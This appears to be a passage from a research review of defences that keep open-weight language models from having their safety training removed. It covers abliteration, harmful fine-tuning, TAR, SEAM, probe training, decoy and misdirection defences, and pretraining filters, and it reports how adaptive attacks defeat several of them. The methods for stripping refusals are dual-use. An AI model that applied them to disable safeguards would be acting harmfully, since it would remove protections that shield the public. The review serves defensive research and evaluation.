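Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, propose a version called abliteration-resistant tuning. At each training step, it simulates the edit at each layer and selects the layer where the edit makes harmful text most likely. It then adjusts the real weights so that the edited model would be less likely to produce that text. A second loss term trains the unedited model to keep giving safe replies.

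In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this defence lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93 to 49 per cent, but the model also refused 11 per cent of harmless requests, having refused none before. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate fell from 99 to 65 per cent. The scoring favours the attacker, because a request counts as answered if any of many variants of the edit produced a harmful reply. The protection didn't extend to harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 77 per cent of the time on the same Llama model with or without the defence.

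### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tampering attack resistance (TAR) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. During training, it simulates several steps of a harmful fine-tune, checks whether the resulting model still prefers refusals, and changes the starting weights to make that more likely. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text close to the original model's.

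SEAM, a "self-destructive" safeguard, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and u the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A small fine-tuning step of size η changes the weights by −ηg, which changes the harmless loss by about

−η (u · g)

SEAM trains the model to make the cosine between the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses as negative as possible. If both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, a step of length 0.1 against the harmful gradient lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the harmless loss by about 0.08. An attacker who fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests therefore also makes it less competent.

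Kuo and colleagues trained both safeguards into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Harmful fine-tuning succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time against the ordinary model, 73.4 per cent against SEAM and 50.4 per cent against TAR. TAR gave better protection but reduced general knowledge much more, lowering scores from 68.0 to 47.4 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for SEAM. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on TAR's data to make the comparison even, so SEAM may do better in its original form.

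They also found that defences built to stop fine-tuning often fail against simpler edits that involve no training. The algebra of SEAM suggests why. Its formula describes small steps along a gradient, close to the released weights, so the training doesn't prepare the model for an edit that moves the weights elsewhere in a single step. Kuo and colleagues give the more basic reason that these safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place.

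Even the narrower claim, that a model resists fine-tuning, is easy to overstate. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence in a 2024 paper on the durability of safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the lesson as being that small differences in training settings can remove a supposedly tamper-resistant safeguard. A defender who reports a low attack success rate has measured one attacker with one set of choices, but a real attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A fair test has to recompute each attack against the defended model and state what the attacker is assumed to have.

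### Disrupting harmful answers

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method trains a model to redirect the activations that normally lead to harmful text, while leaving activations on harmless text unchanged. The trained model tends to break down partway through a harmful answer. In principle, this removes abliteration's usual target, because the protection no longer depends on a refusal signal.

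*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests a related safeguard. It trains an abliterated Llama-3-8B-Instruct to satisfy probes that detect harmful text in the model's activations, and updates the probes as the model changes. It does the same with an early Mistral model that had no safeguards. The trained models explicitly refuse at most 1 per cent of harmful prompts. Instead, they change the subject, write empty placeholders or produce broken text. For example, when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

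Abliteration barely changed these models' harmfulness scores, which moved by between −0.03 and +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same edit raised the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. Variants that refitted the probe from scratch after each step were less reliable, with scores rising by about 0.2 in three of the four.

The researchers fine-tuned the protected Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. This raised the score of the version with the most effective probes from 0.09 to 0.83, while the same training raised the standard Llama model's score from 0.11 to 0.12. When a fifth or more of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the standard one, scored between 0.66 and 0.87.

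The safeguard that resisted abliteration was far more fragile than ordinary safety training when someone fine-tuned the model for harmless purposes. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that the protected model is still a stripped model with a small correction on top, and that further training overrides the correction. If so, the weakness might come more from the starting model than from the method, and the same method might hold up better on a model that had never lost its refusals. New probes fitted to the protected models could still distinguish harmful from harmless text nearly as well as before.

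### Misleading the attacker

Two recent defences assume that attackers will try to remove refusal, and aim to make the attempt fail or backfire. The first adds a decoy signal that appears on harmful prompts, at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction from activations then finds mostly the decoy and deletes that instead. Young reports that this cut the success rate of one attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 88.7 to 18 per cent. However, the defence hides refusal without making it harder to remove. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that success rises back to 65 per cent when the attacker adapts.

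Russinovich's own defence is designed on the assumption that refusal will be removed, and it changes how the model answers afterwards. The training alternates between two states of the same model. In the normal state, the model learns to keep refusing harmful requests and to stay close to the original model on harmless ones. In the other state, with a simulated abliteration switched on, it learns to answer hazardous requests fluently but with a critical error. A second stage samples answers from the model under simulated abliteration and trains it to prefer flawed answers over usable ones.

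A control experiment shows that an edit can act as a switch in this way. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker on certain prompts. With training under simulated abliteration, the marker appeared in 0.55 per cent of replies from the unedited model and 99.98 per cent after a real edit. With training in the normal state, it appeared in 78.31 per cent of replies before the edit and 0.14 per cent after.

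The second pair of numbers shows that abliteration also wiped out the marker, which had nothing to do with refusing. Producing the marker evidently depended on the deleted direction. Abliteration could also remove other behaviours that a developer trains on similar prompts, and an ordinary benchmark wouldn't show the loss.

Russinovich tested the full defence on eight models with requests about chemical and biological hazards. In seven of them, an automatic judge found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 per cent of the abliterated model's answers, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of edit. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached only 20 per cent and failed the test. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance didn't repair the answers. In Qwen3-14B, 53 to 63 per cent of answers to held-out requests were still fatally flawed, compared with 7 to 8 per cent in an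 undefended model trained the same way. The reward was based on whether answers were willing and detailed, regardless of whether they were correct.

By combining many sampled answers, an attacker could reconstruct a usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests with the defended Qwen3-14B, 18 of 24 with the undefended Qwen3-14B, and 15 of 24 with the defended Qwen3.5-27B. The defence is much less effective if the attacker has an independent source of correct information. It also requires that no undefended copy of the model is public, so it cannot protect models already released without it.

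The size of the effect is also uncertain. Adjusting the automatic judge's verdicts to match those of a human expert roughly halved the gain over undefended models, although the gain stayed positive in the models audited. A flawed procedure can still be dangerous. The judge flagged 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs as potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3 per cent of the undefended models' naturally flawed outputs. Someone who downloads an abliterated derivative for harmless reasons could also get confident falsehoods without knowing why. Russinovich has not released a defended model and says any release would need a warning.

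The knowledge remains in the model. Scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry didn't fall by more than noise, so the defended model would rate as dangerous as before on the accuracy half of Dombrowski and colleagues' formula. A linear probe trained on labelled examples could also separate the derivative's flawed answers from its sound ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.97, compared with at most 0.66 in an undefended model). The training seems to have added a policy of answering wrongly on top of the model's existing knowledge, and this policy leaves a clear trace in the activations.

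### Safeguards that start in pre-training

All these defences are applied after the model has learned what it shouldn't pass on. Safety pretraining instead changes the text from which the model first learns. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in which of these methods were used to prepare that text: keeping only safe documents, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging passages by harmfulness, and adding conversations in which an assistant refuses.

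Agnihotri and colleagues gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing a direction from its activations. The model trained with all four ingredients (filtering, rewriting, tags and refusals) kept refusing most harmful prompts, and its refusal rate fell the least of any in the series. Filtering plus rewriting gave the highest refusal rate before the edit, but much of that refusal disappeared afterward. Adding tags to that mixture made it hold up well, and adding refusals also helped. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of signals spreads safety across the model's representations, so a single edit can't reach all of it.

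This evidence is suggestive but has problems. Fifty harmful prompts to one small model can't precisely separate the effects of different ingredients. Qwen3 lost no refusals in the test, yet Russinovich stripped a Qwen3 model without difficulty, which suggests that the test's edit was weak. The description of the edit is also odd. According to the paper, the researchers subtracted each group's own mean from the activations, then took the main axis of variation as the refusal direction. But subtracting the group means removes the gap between harmful and harmless prompts that normally defines that direction. Either the description is slightly wrong, or the edit removed something else, in which case a model that survived it might not survive standard abliteration.

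The test is also a poor measure of filtering, because it counts refusals. Filtering is meant to keep a model from learning harmful information, and a model without that information can comply with every request and still be harmless. The smallest of Carleo and colleagues' coding models was roughly like this: it rarely refused, but often failed at what it was asked to do.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) proposes defending open-weight models against tampering by filtering hazardous material out of their pretraining data. Of all the approaches here, this one answers the original argument most directly, because if the ability isn't there, abliteration has nothing to expose, however thin the control is.

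Filtering training data requires the developer to decide what is hazardous before training starts, and a broad filter could also remove material that doctors or security engineers need. As Russinovich points out, filtering can't help models that are already trained. It works better for knowledge that comes in identifiable documents, such as the details of a particular pathogen, than for skills that grow out of general competence, such as writing fraudulent emails. No filter could remove that skill without also removing the ability to write ordinary emails.

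A filtered model can also learn the missing information later. In one of Russinovich's experiments, fine-tuning an undefended model on deliberately falsified answers cut the share of critical details it got right from 53 to 16 per cent, which shows how readily fine-tuning changes what a model will state as fact. Fine-tuning on accurate material could presumably make a filtered model more accurate, and someone could also paste the missing facts into a prompt. In both cases the attacker has to find the information elsewhere first, which is much harder than deleting one direction. The decisive test would compare whether filtered and unfiltered models answer correctly, rather than how often they refuse, after stripping and after further training.

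### Are newer models harder to strip?

If developers had begun to spread refusal more widely, recent models might resist its removal better than older ones, and some people who make derivatives say that recent models do. Young compared five pairs of earlier and later releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. After several kinds of edit with the same search effort, an automatic judge counted how many of 972 harmful prompts each model still refused.

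Newer models were not always harder to strip of their safety training. Depending on the model pair and the kind of edit, the later release kept between 26 percentage points less refusal than its predecessor and 37 points more. Only one increase, in OLMo, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In Gemma, one increase came entirely from prompts about malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. An audit using a single model pair or a single collection of prompts could therefore have made newer models look either more or less resistant.

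A model can keep more refusal after an edit for reasons other than representing refusal in more dimensions. It may have refused more to begin with, its later layers may make up for what the edit removed, or the prompts used to estimate the refusal direction may suit one model better than another.

Architecture also matters, because the entry-by-entry rescaling in models such as Gemma 2 can undo part of an edit, even when refusal uses only one dimension and the edit to the weights is perfect. Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited layer writes (−4, 3), which has no component along it. If the model has learned to multiply the second entry by 2, the stream receives (−4, 6), which has a component of 2.4 along the refusal direction.

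The easy cases are just as ambiguous, because several separate signals may feed into the one direction whose deletion stops the refusals. Comparing kinds of edit doesn't help either, because the ones Young used differ simultaneously in how many dimensions they change, what they optimise and how they search. To find out whether refusal has become more distributed, we would need measurements inside the original models that Young did not take, such as how many directions independently control refusal in the old and new releases, and how strongly later layers compensate when one of those directions is missing.
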